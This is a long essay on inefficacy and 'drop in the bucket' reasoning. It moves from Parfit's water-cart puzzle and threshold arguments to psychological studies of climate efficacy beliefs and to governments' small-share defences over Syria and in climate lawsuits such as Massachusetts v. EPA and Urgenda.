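| What the donor believes about the number of other gifts | Chance that it is exactly 999 | Expected number of villagers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Equally likely to be anything from 950 to 1,049 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
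| 99% likely to be below 600, with the other 1% spread evenly from 600 to 1,599 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |

The gift is the same size in all three rows, but it is worth much more than average when the total is likely to be close to the threshold and almost nothing otherwise.

Budolfson argues that people are often in the position described in the last row. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. One purchase would cause one extra shirt to be printed on average only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being part of a total of exactly 18,001. Given Richard's sales history, the real chance is far lower. The unsold shirts act as a buffer, and Budolfson thinks that waste and slack in the meat supply can have a similar effect.

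Kagan accepts part of this. He agrees that if a shopper knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, the purchase would do no harm to any chicken. But he thinks shoppers hardly ever have such information. Budolfson replies, in effect, that shoppers don't need to know the exact total if they know that the threshold is far away.

Much therefore depends on how the thresholds are spaced. Kagan's butcher has one at every 25 sales, so a shopper who knows the day's total only to within a few dozen has no reason to think that any particular number of sales since the last threshold is more likely than another. Richard has only one threshold that matters, and it is about 2,000 sales above his best month. Whether a real market is more like the butcher's shop or Richard's basement depends on how businesses set their orders, which is an empirical question.

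Defenders of expected value reply that if a large fall in sales would reduce production, there must be thresholds somewhere. A buyer who doesn't know where the thresholds are has no reason to think their own purchase is less likely than anyone else's to cross one, so the expected effect of one purchase should be close to the average effect of many. This is a good reply when buyers are ignorant of the thresholds, but it doesn't apply to buyers who know as much as Richard's customers.

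*When is inefficacy objectionable*, a 2020 blog post, responds by asking how many people would have to change their behaviour to break through a buffer. It argues that the best reasons for one person not to bother apply equally to a group. In Richard's case, a campaign that won him 1,000 extra customers would be as ineffective as a single purchase. This removes some of the paradox, since we no longer have to explain how acts that do nothing separately do so much together. But a group of several thousand could break through the buffer. One person might then do more good by persuading others than by acting alone, and Parfit thinks that people who could persuade a group to do better ought to do so.

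Budolfson also points out an odd consequence of judging each purchase by its effects. If factory farms deliberately bred and wasted more animals, they could make the buffer so large that no single purchase had any effect. The farms' worse behaviour would then make buying their meat harder to criticise.

### Effects that nobody can feel

The threshold calculation doesn't obviously apply to the water cart, because no single pint seems to take the men from thirst to relief. Parfit shows why it is still hard to deny that the pints matter. If a man's thirst cannot become less painful unless he can notice the difference, then adding the 101st pint to the cart leaves his pain at least as bad as before, and so does adding the 102nd. If we continue to the thousandth pint, we have to conclude that a man who drinks a full pint is in at least as much pain as a man who drinks a tenth of one.

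Since this is absurd, Parfit rejects the assumption that pain can't change without the person noticing. People make small mistakes about other experiences, he argues, so they could make small mistakes about how much their thirst hurts. His case doesn't depend entirely on this argument, since even readers who reject imperceptible benefits can accept that the donors together relieve the men's thirst, and that this gives each donor a reason to pour.

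Kagan finds the idea of an imperceptible pain hard to believe, and argues instead that at least one step in every case is perceptible. A torture machine, for example, might have a thousand switches, each of which increases the current very slightly. When asked whether he is in pain, the victim says "no" with every switch off and "yes" with every switch on. Somewhere in between, one more switch must change his answer. The change may be tiny, such as reporting mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. But if his answers honestly describe how he feels, that switch has made a difference to his pain.

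On this view, the water cart also has many small thresholds. The last 900 pints together let 1,000 men each drink a full pint instead of a tenth of one. On average, each of those 900 pints provides slightly more relief than one man gets from the extra nine tenths. A donor who didn't know how many others would pour, or which pints would make a noticeable difference, could reasonably expect to do about that much good.

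The argument is weakest where it infers the victim's feelings from his answers. A man on the borderline between discomfort and pain might change his answer because he is unsure which word to use, even though he feels the same. Kagan replies that these are immediate reports of experience, so a difference in the reports is good evidence of a difference in the experience. That seems right for large differences, but less convincing for one extra report in a hundred.

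In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) makes the case harder by increasing the numbers to ten thousand men and ten thousand pints. Each donor now gives each man no more than an extra drop, and it seems very doubtful that one drop could change how he feels. Nefsky argues that an act can help bring something about even if the result would have been the same without it, so she does not conclude that donors should keep their water.

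Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton and thinks of her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory, although she doesn't believe it will decide the election. Nefsky thinks the woman gets something important right. On Nefsky's account, a contribution is not superfluous if, at the time, the good outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people contribute. By this test, the 101st pint helps because the men may yet stay thirsty for lack of water in the cart, but a pint poured into a full cart doesn't help.

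Nefsky insists that donors need a reason to pour that is connected to the men's thirst. Other philosophers have suggested that people should pour to show solidarity or to do their part. But if a pint is useless, it is hard to see how pouring it counts as doing one's part in relieving thirst. And a donor who only wants to show solidarity could do so without giving any water, for example by holding up a banner.

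In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo disputes Nefsky's solution. An obvious difficulty is that if the men will feel exactly the same with or without the pint, it isn't clear what they gain from being helped in this sense. Nefsky's account also gives no measure of how strong the reason to help is. Suppose a donor could take the pint to one thirsty man nearby instead of pouring it into the cart. The donor could use expected value to compare the two acts, at least roughly, but couldn't compare them knowing only that both would help.

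The feeling that helping is pointless is therefore plainly mistaken when a gift would meet one person's need in full, whatever happens to everyone else. When people pool their contributions, or when nothing happens below a threshold, the feeling might be right, and it takes an argument to show otherwise. That argument depends on whether the cart has room, how many others are likely to pour, and how close the total is to a point that matters. It doesn't depend on the number of thirsty men alone, because doubling that number would halve each man's share of a pint but double the number who drink.

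## Climate change: individuals who think their part is too small

Nobody can point to a person helped by turning down the heating, so it is more like pouring a pint into Parfit's water cart than buying medicine for one child. Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum (2017), in *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior*, cite official American figures suggesting that simple changes at home could save six tonnes of carbon dioxide per household each year. The world was emitting about 34 billion tonnes a year, so one household's saving was also a tiny share of the total, about one part in 5.7 billion. The same changes in every American household would save nearly 700 million tonnes a year, still only 2% of world emissions.

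### How surveys measure the belief

The International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries, has measured "environmental efficacy" since 1993. *Environmental Efficacy (ISSP)* (Urban, Grüning and Knopf, 2025) defines this as people's belief that they can act in environmentally friendly ways and that doing so has a positive effect. The measure therefore combines self-efficacy with response efficacy.

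Other researchers ask narrower questions, and small differences in wording matter. Salomon and colleagues asked, "How effective is individual effort in combating climate change?" *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* asked how much an action would help if many people did it. A man could believe, without contradiction, that driving less would help enormously if everyone did it and that his own driving makes no difference, but the second question would measure only the first belief.

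*Efficacy Beliefs and Natural Resource Conservation* (Scaglioni, Albertoni and colleagues, 2026), the most recent meta-analysis, combined 50 studies of people saving water or energy, or protecting soil, forests and wildlife. Self-efficacy had a correlation of 0.41 with behaviour, accounting for about 17% of the variation, and response efficacy had a correlation of 0.34, accounting for about 12%. Their correlations with intentions were slightly higher, at 0.47 and 0.36. Collective efficacy had a correlation of 0.28 with intentions and behaviour combined, accounting for about 8% of the variation.

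Collective efficacy may have come last because Scaglioni and colleagues excluded indirect actions such as signing petitions, where believing that a group can succeed should matter most. The results also varied a lot between studies, and neither culture, gender, occupation nor the method of collecting answers explained why.

Many of these studies are also weak evidence about tiny contributions to a global problem. A farmer who protects the soil on his own land gets much of the benefit himself. So does someone who adapts to climate change, for example by taking precautions in a heatwave. *Prosociality and Personality* reports that an earlier meta-analysis by van Valkengoed and Steg found that people adapt more if they believe they can and believe it will work. But precautions can protect the person who takes them whatever everyone else does, so nobody has reason to dismiss them as a drop in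 the bucket.

### Belief and behaviour can each affect the other

The association between belief and behaviour can look very strong. *Adolescents’ impairment due to climate anxiety is associated with self-efficacy* reports a survey in Quebec. Among adolescents who never believed they could help address climate change, an estimated 2.3% often or always tried to reduce behaviour that contributed to it. Among those who often or always believed they could help, the figure was 55.8%.

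We can't tell from this survey whether the teenagers' doubts or their inaction came first. Some may have done nothing because they thought it would be useless. Others may not have wanted to give up lifts in the family car, and found it convenient to say that doing so would be useless. Changing their habits may also have made some teenagers more confident. Scaglioni and colleagues suspect that influence runs in both directions, because households that already save water are confident that they can.

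They also describe a study in which people who felt confident about easy water-saving measures, such as washing only full loads of laundry, were more likely to have taken harder ones, such as installing low-flow taps, nine months later. The confidence came before the behaviour, but caring a lot about saving water might explain both.

In a survey of 145 Americans by Salomon and colleagues, the belief that individuals can affect climate change had a correlation of 0.42 with plans to save energy. The association fell to 0.18 once the researchers accounted for political views, belief in climate change and negative feelings about it, so general concern about the climate seems to explain part of the link.

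### Telling people that their actions matter, or that they don't

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing the belief and seeing whether behaviour changes too. In their second study, Salomon and colleagues gave 436 American adults one of two short articles. One described saving energy as easy and said it greatly reduced a person's own carbon emissions. The other described it as difficult and said it had almost no effect on global emissions.

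| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Encouraging article | Discouraging article | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of individual action | 4.96 | 3.37 | 0.90 |
| Intention to save energy | 4.85 | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| Saving energy is a moral matter | 4.76 | 4.40 | 0.28 |

The articles' claims about emissions differed, but both could be true of the same household. As with the refugee camps, the main difference was the denominator, which was one person's emissions in one article and the whole world's in the other. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of drop-in-the-bucket thinking, except that the articles also differed on how hard it is to save energy. Readers of the discouraging article may have planned to do less partly because saving energy sounded like hard work.

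Salomon and colleagues think that people who see no connection between their heating and anyone's suffering stop thinking of heating as a moral matter, and so lose one of their reasons to turn it down. The ratings fit this explanation, but people answered all the questions in one sitting, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain.

The articles changed belief by 0.90 standard deviations and intentions by 0.31, about a third as much. That ratio is close to the correlation of 0.42 in the first survey, which suggests that the belief's effect on intentions may explain a good part of the correlation. However, people who have just read that their efforts are pointless may also report weaker intentions because they think the researchers expect them to.

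In the third study, 296 people read the encouraging article, the discouraging article or a neutral paragraph about climate change. A week later, 221 of them returned to say whether they had driven less, used less energy and so on. People who had read a more encouraging text tended to report saving more energy, with a rank correlation of 0.15. If we compared two people who had read different texts, the one with the more encouraging text would have reported saving more about 57 times in 100, counting ties as half. The averages suggest that the discouraging article reduced reported energy saving more than the encouraging one increased it.

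This result is fragile. It was only just significant after the researchers adjusted for people's politics and earlier attitudes to climate change, and it relied on self-reported behaviour. The articles also no longer affected people's intentions, which is strange given that they apparently affected behaviour. Salomon and colleagues see this as a sign that participants were not simply repeating the article's message, but the result for behaviour could also be due to chance.

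### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

A much larger experiment gives less reason for optimism about changing behaviour. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, analysed answers from 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned people to 12 groups of about 5,000 each. Eleven groups received different interventions, and a control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and support for climate policies from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a fact about food emissions on social media. Finally, they could search up to eight pages of numbers for ones that fitted a rule, and each completed page paid for planting one real tree.

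One intervention was about collective efficacy. Its message was that there was still time to make a difference if people would "come together and demand systemic change". Its examples of success included the recovery of the ozone layer and protests that led five American governors to build a charging network for electric vehicles.

The message about collective action increased belief in climate change, even among people who were initially fairly sceptical. It also increased support for climate policies, though not among sceptics. The gains were small. The most effective of the 11 interventions raised average belief by 2.3 points and average policy support by 2.6 points, and this message was not the most effective on either measure. It did not increase tree planting.

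The tree-planting task was an odd test of this message, because readers learned that people can win policy changes by acting together and then could search for numbers on their own. About 53% of the control group completed all eight pages, which left limited room for improvement. None of the four outcomes measured whether people thought individual or collective action would work, so we can't tell whether the message changed the belief it targeted.

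No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that interventions that made the dangers of climate change more vivid may have made planting a few trees seem futile. That would be drop-in-the-bucket thinking, since participants knew that each page they completed would get a tree planted. But the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained and five other interventions appeared to increase planting, though the message about collective action was not one of them.

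### Information about impact does not always change plans

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* tested 17 interventions on 7,624 American adults and measured their beliefs about impact. Some participants learned from a quiz or a text how much various actions would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. They gave these actions higher impact ratings than the control group did, but were no more likely to plan on doing them. Information about people's carbon footprints had the same result.

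The most effective way to change people's plans was to have them imagine living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. This did not change how much impact they thought the actions would have. It seems that people can plan to do something without coming to see it as more effective, and vice versa.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Salomon and colleagues, but the two experiments changed different beliefs. Participants in the larger one were asked how much an action would help if many people did it. The quiz could have convinced someone that flying less would make a huge difference if millions did it, without making their own flights seem any more important. The two interventions that most increased self-efficacy, writing a letter to a child to read in the future and listing the personal benefits of greener habits, strengthened people's plans. These exercises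 also had other effects, such as arousing hope and anger, so the increase in self-efficacy may not be why they worked.

### Fear and the ability to respond

Campaigners often try to frighten people about the climate. The extended parallel process model, a theory from health communication that Kim Witte proposed in 1992, predicts when this will backfire. According to the textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*, it is the most widely used theory of frightening messages.

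In the model, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they aren't worried, they ignore the message. If they are, they consider whether they could do what the message recommends (self-efficacy) and whether it would work (response efficacy). If they are confident about both, they try to control the danger, for example by getting a tetanus vaccine. People who are frightened but see no useful response try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the threat or get angry with whoever is warning them.

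The key prediction is an interaction, in which the effect of fear depends on efficacy. Suppose a frightening leaflet raises vaccination by ten percentage points among people who trust the vaccine and by two points among people who don't. The interaction is the eight-point difference. To test it properly, researchers need four groups, one for each combination of high or low fear and high or low efficacy.

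Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) supported the model, finding that behaviour changed most when strong fear accompanied a high-efficacy message. Bigsby and Albarracín's *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022) explains that later evidence is weaker, and that Witte and Allen tested the interaction with an ordinary analysis of variance rather than the version designed for meta-analysis. In 2007 de Hoog and others estimated interactions between threat and response efficacy of only 0.09 to 0.14 standard deviations, none significant. In 2013 Peters and others found a significant effect of 0.31 on behaviour in favour of high efficacy, but from only six comparisons.

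Bigsby and Albarracín combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Frightening messages worked better when they said that the recommended action was effective. Adding that people were capable of taking the action did not make the messages work better, and the researchers found no difference when the message cast doubt on whether the action worked. The first result supports part of the model, but the other two do not. The model predicts that frightened people who learn that a response is useless will be especially likely to give up. Most of these comparisons come from different experiments, though, and the messages may have differed in other ways.

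Fear and efficacy also did not interact as predicted in the climate studies by Salomon and colleagues. The researchers tested for this interaction 14 times and found one significant result, about what chance would produce. In a pilot study with 282 people, they tried to vary fear directly, but participants were very afraid of climate change whatever they read. An interaction would be hard to detect if nearly everyone is already frightened.

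The model may also fit vaccines better than heating. A vaccine can protect the person who takes it, but no household can prevent a flood by using less gas. A campaign to save gas therefore can't truthfully promise that one household's effort will remove the threat, and would have to appeal to collective efficacy, which isn't part of the original model. Research on eco-anxiety, or distress about the environment, hasn't settled whether worry leads to action. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) describes earlier findings that range from paralysis to action.

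### Hopeful endings and hopeless ones

If gloomy messages make people feel helpless, how a climate appeal ends should matter. Researchers tested this in three experiments with American adults. In the first two, with 200 and 449 participants, people who saw a pessimistic ending rated the risk of climate change about 0.4 points higher on an eight-point scale than those who saw an optimistic one. The difference in the first experiment just missed statistical significance.

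The third experiment had a nationally representative sample of 1,115 people and added a fatalistic ending suggesting it was too late to turn things around. Participants said how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 4, that their own actions influenced climate change. The three endings made no detectable difference to their answers (p = .76), although the sample was large enough to detect a gap of about a fifth of a point. People found the pessimistic and fatalistic versions more emotionally intense than the optimistic one.

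The researchers found that people who felt more emotion believed more strongly in their own influence, and concluded that gloomy endings strengthen this belief by arousing emotion. But the endings did not change the belief overall, and people who already think their actions matter may be more moved by the subject. The experiment also doesn't show that fatalism is harmless. Participants rated the fatalistic ending as only slightly more negative than the pessimistic one, and the researchers didn't measure what participants did afterwards.

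A more recent experiment suggests that vivid messages can make success seem less likely. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had 1,654 American parents read about a good and a bad climate future, either in a factual report or in letters that an AI had written in the voice of a stranger or of their own child in 2050. The letters increased parents' empathy for future generations, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or on whether they donated a 50-cent bonus to plant trees. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, but this finding was exploratory. More people in the letter groups had dropped out of the analysis because they did not read both scenarios, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

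### A small share is different from people beyond help

The discouraging article by Salomon and colleagues is about a tiny share of global emissions, and the suggested explanation for the fall in tree planting is about a few trees set against an enormous problem, so both concern drop-in-the-bucket thinking. None of these climate experiments tests pseudoinefficacy in the strict sense, because participants were never told that particular victims were beyond help and then asked about helping others.

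The fatalistic ending, which claimed it was too late to improve anything, comes closest to pseudoinefficacy. But if that were true, acting would really be useless, whereas a donor in the pseudoinefficacy experiments could still help one child.

A strict test of pseudoinefficacy could ask people to give money for a sea wall that would protect one coastal village. Half of them would also read about a neighbouring village that the sea will flood whatever anyone does. The wall would protect the first village equally well either way, so if the second group gave less, the most likely reason would be that they had read about people they could not help. An appeal to cut emissions would be a poor test, because no one person's emissions determine whether a particular village floods.

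### Futility as an excuse

People who would rather not change their habits have a motive to believe that changing them is useless. Salomon and colleagues connect this to moral disengagement, Bandura's term for the ways people avoid guilt when they act against their own standards. Someone who wants a warm house in winter can keep the heating on with a clear conscience if they believe one house makes no difference.

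Experiments that change people's beliefs about efficacy show that doubt can reduce willingness to act. They can't show how often the doubt is an excuse, produced by unwillingness to act. To test for that, researchers would have to make an action more expensive or inconvenient without changing what it achieves, and see whether people then rated it as less effective.

Support for policies can also help distinguish sincere doubt from excuses. People who sincerely think their own part is too small have no reason to oppose a rule that makes everyone act, and may have good reason to want one, whereas people who mainly want to avoid the effort or expense would probably dislike the rule too. In the second study by Salomon and colleagues, readers of the discouraging article planned to save less energy themselves but supported just as many policies to reward saving or penalise waste, such as a fee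 on plastic bags. This is what we would expect if the article had made them doubt only their individual influence. But supporting a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice, so people may still use the smallness of their part as an excuse in daily life.

Some people accept that driving less would help a little, but prefer to let other people do it. Telling these free riders that their contribution matters would not persuade them to act, because they already believe it. They might respond better to a fuel tax, or to evidence that their neighbours are doing their share.

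An excuse can also be correct. A passenger who says the plane will fly anyway may only want a reason to take a holiday, but whether it would fly without them doesn't depend on their motive.

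## Governments that say their part is too small: Syria and the climate courts

Governments sometimes argue, like the airline passenger, that nothing they do will change the result. Psychologists have not tested whether institutions are prone to pseudoinefficacy. The students in the refugee camp experiments only imagined being officials, and Västfjäll lists organisations that allocate help as an open question in the project's final report. The people who run an organisation can lose the warm glow of helping, but the organisation itself has no feelings, and it can employ analysts to work out what a programme would achieve. Results from experiments on students may therefore not apply to a cabinet or an agency.

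### "We can't fix Syria"

In early 2014 the Syrian civil war was entering its fourth year, and one in four people in Lebanon was a Syrian refugee. Västfjäll and colleagues suggested at the end of their 2014 manuscript that pseudoinefficacy partly explained why the United States had not intervened to protect civilians. An official close to President Obama had defended the policy by saying, "We can't fix Syria." The researchers replied that this might be true, but the country could still protect millions of lives. They also quoted the columnist Michael Gerson, who blamed "strategic despair" brought on by arguments that any rescue would be inadequate, late or risky. The researchers agreed about the risk, but thought the other two objections undervalued what a rescue could achieve.

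The reply is sound but incomplete. Ending a war and keeping some civilians alive are different aims, and failing at the first is no reason to give up the second. But the intervention they had in mind was a safe zone with food, shelter and medical care, which is much harder to provide than clean water. They accepted that it would need soldiers, that it might look like a plot to overthrow the Syrian government or another Western attack on a Muslim country, and that soldiers and aid workers might die.

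The wider war could also have reduced the number of people a safe zone saved, whereas the second drowning child does not endanger the first. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, which the United Nations had declared a safe area, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. An official who doubted that anyone could restrain the armies around a safe zone had a good reason to doubt that the zone would work.

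Västfjäll and colleagues were also too quick to count "questionable analogies" with Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan among the ingredients of pseudoinefficacy. Past interventions are some of the only evidence about whether a new one would succeed. Someone who concluded from Iraq that foreign troops make matters worse might have been wrong about Syria, but not because they were thinking of people they couldn't help.

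One remark by one official is weak evidence. The official may only have been rejecting calls to end the war by force. By then the United States had given more than $1 billion in humanitarian aid for Syrians, which suggests its leaders didn't think that helping only some of them was pointless.

### Security against foreign lives

Slovic has proposed another explanation for such decisions, the prominence effect. In *Countering the Prominence Effect*, Delaney and Slovic describe it as a way of avoiding hard trade-offs. People may know that two things matter without knowing how much of one they would give up for the other. They then tend to pick the option that is better on the one that is easier to defend.

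In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic reported an experiment that shows how this works. One group chose between two road-safety programmes. The first would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the second would leave 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds chose the first. Another group saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally good. Nearly all of their answers implied that preventing 70 more casualties was not worth the extra $43 million. People apparently gave more weight to casualties when they had to choose a programme than when they had to fill in the missing figure.

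Delaney and Slovic suggest that national security plays the same part in decisions about intervention. A president can easily justify protecting American soldiers to Congress and the public, but would find it harder to justify risking their lives for foreigners whom nobody at home can name. Officials who sincerely value foreign lives may therefore give them little weight in practice without noticing.

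This differs from pseudoinefficacy because the official doesn't have to think the rescue would achieve little, or feel worse about it because of the people it can't reach. The official could put security first even if the intervention would save everyone in danger. The remedy would also differ. Making officials state how many lives would justify a given risk might help, whereas reminding them how many people they could save would not help much if they already knew.

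The prominence effect fits some of what happened next. In September 2014 the United States began bombing Islamic State in Syria, which it saw as a threat to its own security, but it still did not use force to protect civilians from the Syrian government. This also fits the simpler idea that governments deliberately put their own citizens first. Delaney and Slovic compare what leaders choose with what they say they value, and leaders may overstate their concern for foreigners. The theory also gives no way to predict which consideration will be prominent, since casualties prevailed in the road-safety experiment. Delaney and Slovic offer their account as a hypothesis and note that secrecy makes national security decisions hard to study.

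### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

The photograph of Alan Kurdi, the Syrian boy whom many newspapers called Aylan, increased donations only briefly. Västfjäll reports that donations to one Swedish appeal rose from 70,000 kronor a day to 4 million on 3 September 2015, the day after the photograph appeared. But about 1,060 people also signed up as monthly donors to the Swedish Red Cross that September, compared with about 100 in August.

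The war was no smaller on 3 September than it had been two days earlier, and a krona bought no more food. If people had been holding back because their gifts felt like a drop in the bucket, the photograph overcame that feeling without changing the facts behind it. But it is at least as likely that most of them had not been thinking about Syria at all.

Västfjäll also credits the photograph with moving governments, and mentions that Germany and Austria opened their borders. They did so within days, but thousands of refugees were already walking from Hungary towards Austria, so both governments would have had to respond anyway. The war itself changed little. Although donors could act on the photograph in a minute, Obama still faced the same obstacles to intervening in Syria. Russia made intervention more dangerous when it began its own bombing campaign there at the end of the month. In June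 2016, 51 State Department officials signed an internal memo calling for military strikes against the Syrian government, but Obama did not order them.

### The small-share defence in Massachusetts v. EPA

We know about government thinking on Syria mainly from remarks and leaks, but in climate cases governments have set out their case in full and judges have answered it. The governments' argument, the small-share defence, is that one country or agency emits so little of the world's greenhouse gas that cutting its emissions would not prevent any particular harm, so a court has no reason to order the cut.

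In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It explained, in a passage Justice Antonin Scalia quotes in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that American vehicles were only one of many sources and that regulating them would be "an inefficient, piecemeal approach". Massachusetts and others sued. To bring a case in federal court, they had to show that they had suffered or would suffer harm, that the EPA's refusal contributed to it, and that a ruling could help remedy it. The EPA replied that the contribution was insignificant and that growing emissions in countries such as China and India would probably offset any cut.

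In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected this defence. They accepted that the rising sea was already taking coastal land in Massachusetts, much of it owned by the state. Agencies rarely solve a huge problem "in one fell regulatory swoop", they wrote, so protecting every small step from challenge would block most lawsuits against regulators. They also held that a plaintiff only has to show that a ruling would slow or reduce global warming, even if it wouldn't cure the whole problem.

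The majority also said that the step was not small. American transport emitted more than 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total. If it had been a country, it would have been the third-largest emitter, behind the European Union and China.

In Massachusetts v. EPA, the Supreme Court answered the argument about China and India by saying that a cut at home would slow the growth of global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere". This is right if China's emissions will grow by the same amount whether or not Americans drive cleaner cars. The world then ends up with less carbon dioxide than it otherwise would, even though the total still rises. It would be wrong if the American cut caused the Chinese growth, for example by making oil cheaper. EPA would have needed evidence of how much of the cut this substitution would cancel.

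Chief Justice John Roberts and three colleagues dissented. They thought the link between new American cars and lost land in Massachusetts was too speculative, particularly because most emissions came from other countries. On the small-share defence, the majority decided only that Massachusetts could sue, and left open how much good a regulation must do.

### Courts in the Netherlands, Strasbourg and The Hague

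The Dutch Supreme Court went further in 2019, in a case the environmental group Urgenda brought against the government. It upheld an order to cut the country's emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Netherlands produced well under 1% of the world's emissions, and the government argued that its cuts would make little difference.

The judges answered that no cut is negligible, because the world can emit only a limited amount before warming becomes dangerous, and every cut leaves more of that amount unused. They also reasoned that if one country could escape responsibility by pointing to its small share or to other countries' failures, all of them could. Rejecting the excuse makes it possible to hold each country to account and gives the best chance that they will all act. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

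The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar defence in 2024. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, argued that Switzerland was failing to protect them from worsening heatwaves. The government cited the country's small part in global emissions. The judges replied that each state has its own share of responsibility and can't avoid it by pointing to other states. It was enough that reasonable measures would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm, and the women did not have to prove that things would have turned out differently if Switzerland had acted. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had not set a proper limit on its total emissions.

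In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, advised that states must take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state can be responsible for its own failures even though many others contributed to the damage. Responsibility can be assigned even though the harm is cumulative, because scientists can estimate how much each state has emitted. Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA's Claim that U.S. Motor Vehicle Emissions* (2026) highlights the court's statement that the risks "will escalate with every increment of global warming". But the advisory opinion is not binding, and a state seeking compensation would still have to show a sufficiently direct link between another state's wrongdoing and its own losses.

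### Cases that the small emitter won

Other judges have accepted versions of the defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's First Climate Change Decision* (2014) reported that the ruling for Massachusetts had "not proved helpful to non-state plaintiffs". In *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon* (2013), environmental groups wanted Washington State to regulate five oil refineries, which produced about 6% of the state's emissions. A federal appeals court ruled that the groups could not sue, because nobody could trace the local harms they described to such a small share of the world's emissions.

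An Australian federal judge reached a similar conclusion in July 2025, in a case that two leaders from the low-lying Torres Strait Islands brought against the government over its weak climate targets. The judge criticised the targets for neglecting the best available science, but found that the government owed the islanders no duty of care over such high-level policy. The judge also found that the extra emissions would have raised global temperature by an almost immeasurable amount.

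Courts have not agreed on a size below which a contribution stops counting. Columbia Law School cites *Held v. Montana*, in which the state's supreme court found a sufficient link between climate harm and 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from Montana's fossil fuels. That is about a fiftieth of what American road vehicles emit in a year. Court rulings differ partly because the plaintiffs relied on different laws. A court can accept a small contribution more easily when it is deciding whether a government has met a duty to limit emissions than when it is deciding who caused a particular loss.

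### Futility returns in 2026

In February 2026 the EPA repealed all of its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and its 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public. It argued mainly that Congress had never given it the power to make such rules. But the EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the repeal also described the standards as "futile" on the grounds that they could have no material effect on climate change.

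EPA expected American road vehicles to emit about 1.63 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2027, roughly 4% of the world total. It estimated that ending all such emissions would make the world about 0.013°C cooler in 2050 and 0.037°C cooler in 2100, and the sea 1.4 cm lower in 2100. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls these effects trivial and says that they fall within the margin of error for measuring global temperature and sea level. It concludes that the emissions do not "contribute" to the danger in the sense that the Clean Air Act requires.

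A change too small for instruments to detect is still a change, as Parfit argued about the thirsty men. EPA put the 0.037°C at about 3% of the warming expected by 2100, so about 33 sources of that size would account for all of it, and each could claim that its contribution doesn't matter. Columbia Law School makes the same point with countries, since only China, India, Russia and the United States itself emit more than American vehicles do.

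The effect also looks very different when expressed as a number of people. Columbia Law School estimates that an extra 0.037°C would expose about 48.5 million more people to unprecedented heat. The official with the water faced the same contrast, since the 4,500 lives were 1.8% of the camp. EPA fairly objects that its standards would not eliminate every vehicle's emissions, and it also considered a case with half the effect. If exposure falls in proportion, about 25 million more people would still be exposed.

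EPA's argument about cost is better. It says repeal will save Americans over $1.3 trillion, and a rule can do some good without being worth its cost. But to show that the standards aren't worth theirs, EPA would have to compare the cost with the damage they prevent, and a fraction of a degree of warming isn't a measure of damage. Using EPA's own 2023 estimates of the harm from each tonne, Columbia Law School puts the damage from a year of vehicle emissions at about $415 billion, or some $255 a tonne. Much of that harm would fall on other countries, so the comparison also depends on whether an American agency should count harm abroad.

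The 2007 ruling doesn't settle the matter, because EPA used the futility argument then to keep a plaintiff out of court and now uses it to interpret the Clean Air Act. According to Harvard Law School, 24 states and a number of cities and counties challenged the repeal in March. Johansson (2026) reports in *GHG Standards Repeal* that the appeals court had not reached a final decision by early December.

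### A duty that does not wait for others

Someone who turns down the heating can't make the neighbours do the same, and may reasonably wonder whether the effort is worthwhile if they don't. A court, however, can rule that a government must do its part whatever other governments do. It can also apply that rule to the next government that makes the same excuse, which is why the Dutch judges thought that rejecting the excuse would make wider action more likely. EPA reasoned similarly in 2009, when it held that all sources must "do their part" to avoid a collective action problem, though it now disapproves of that reasoning.

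Whether an act helps still matters under a duty of this kind. The Dutch judges relied on the fact that every tonne adds to warming, and the Strasbourg court asked for measures with a real prospect of reducing the harm. Both arguments would be much weaker if a cut at home caused an equal increase abroad. The Dutch government warned that other countries in Europe's carbon market might use the permits freed by Dutch cuts, but the appeal court was not persuaded.

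Courts also depend on governments to obey them. Two months after the Strasbourg ruling, both houses of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. No national court can bind another country, so a government that complies has no guarantee that others will do the same.

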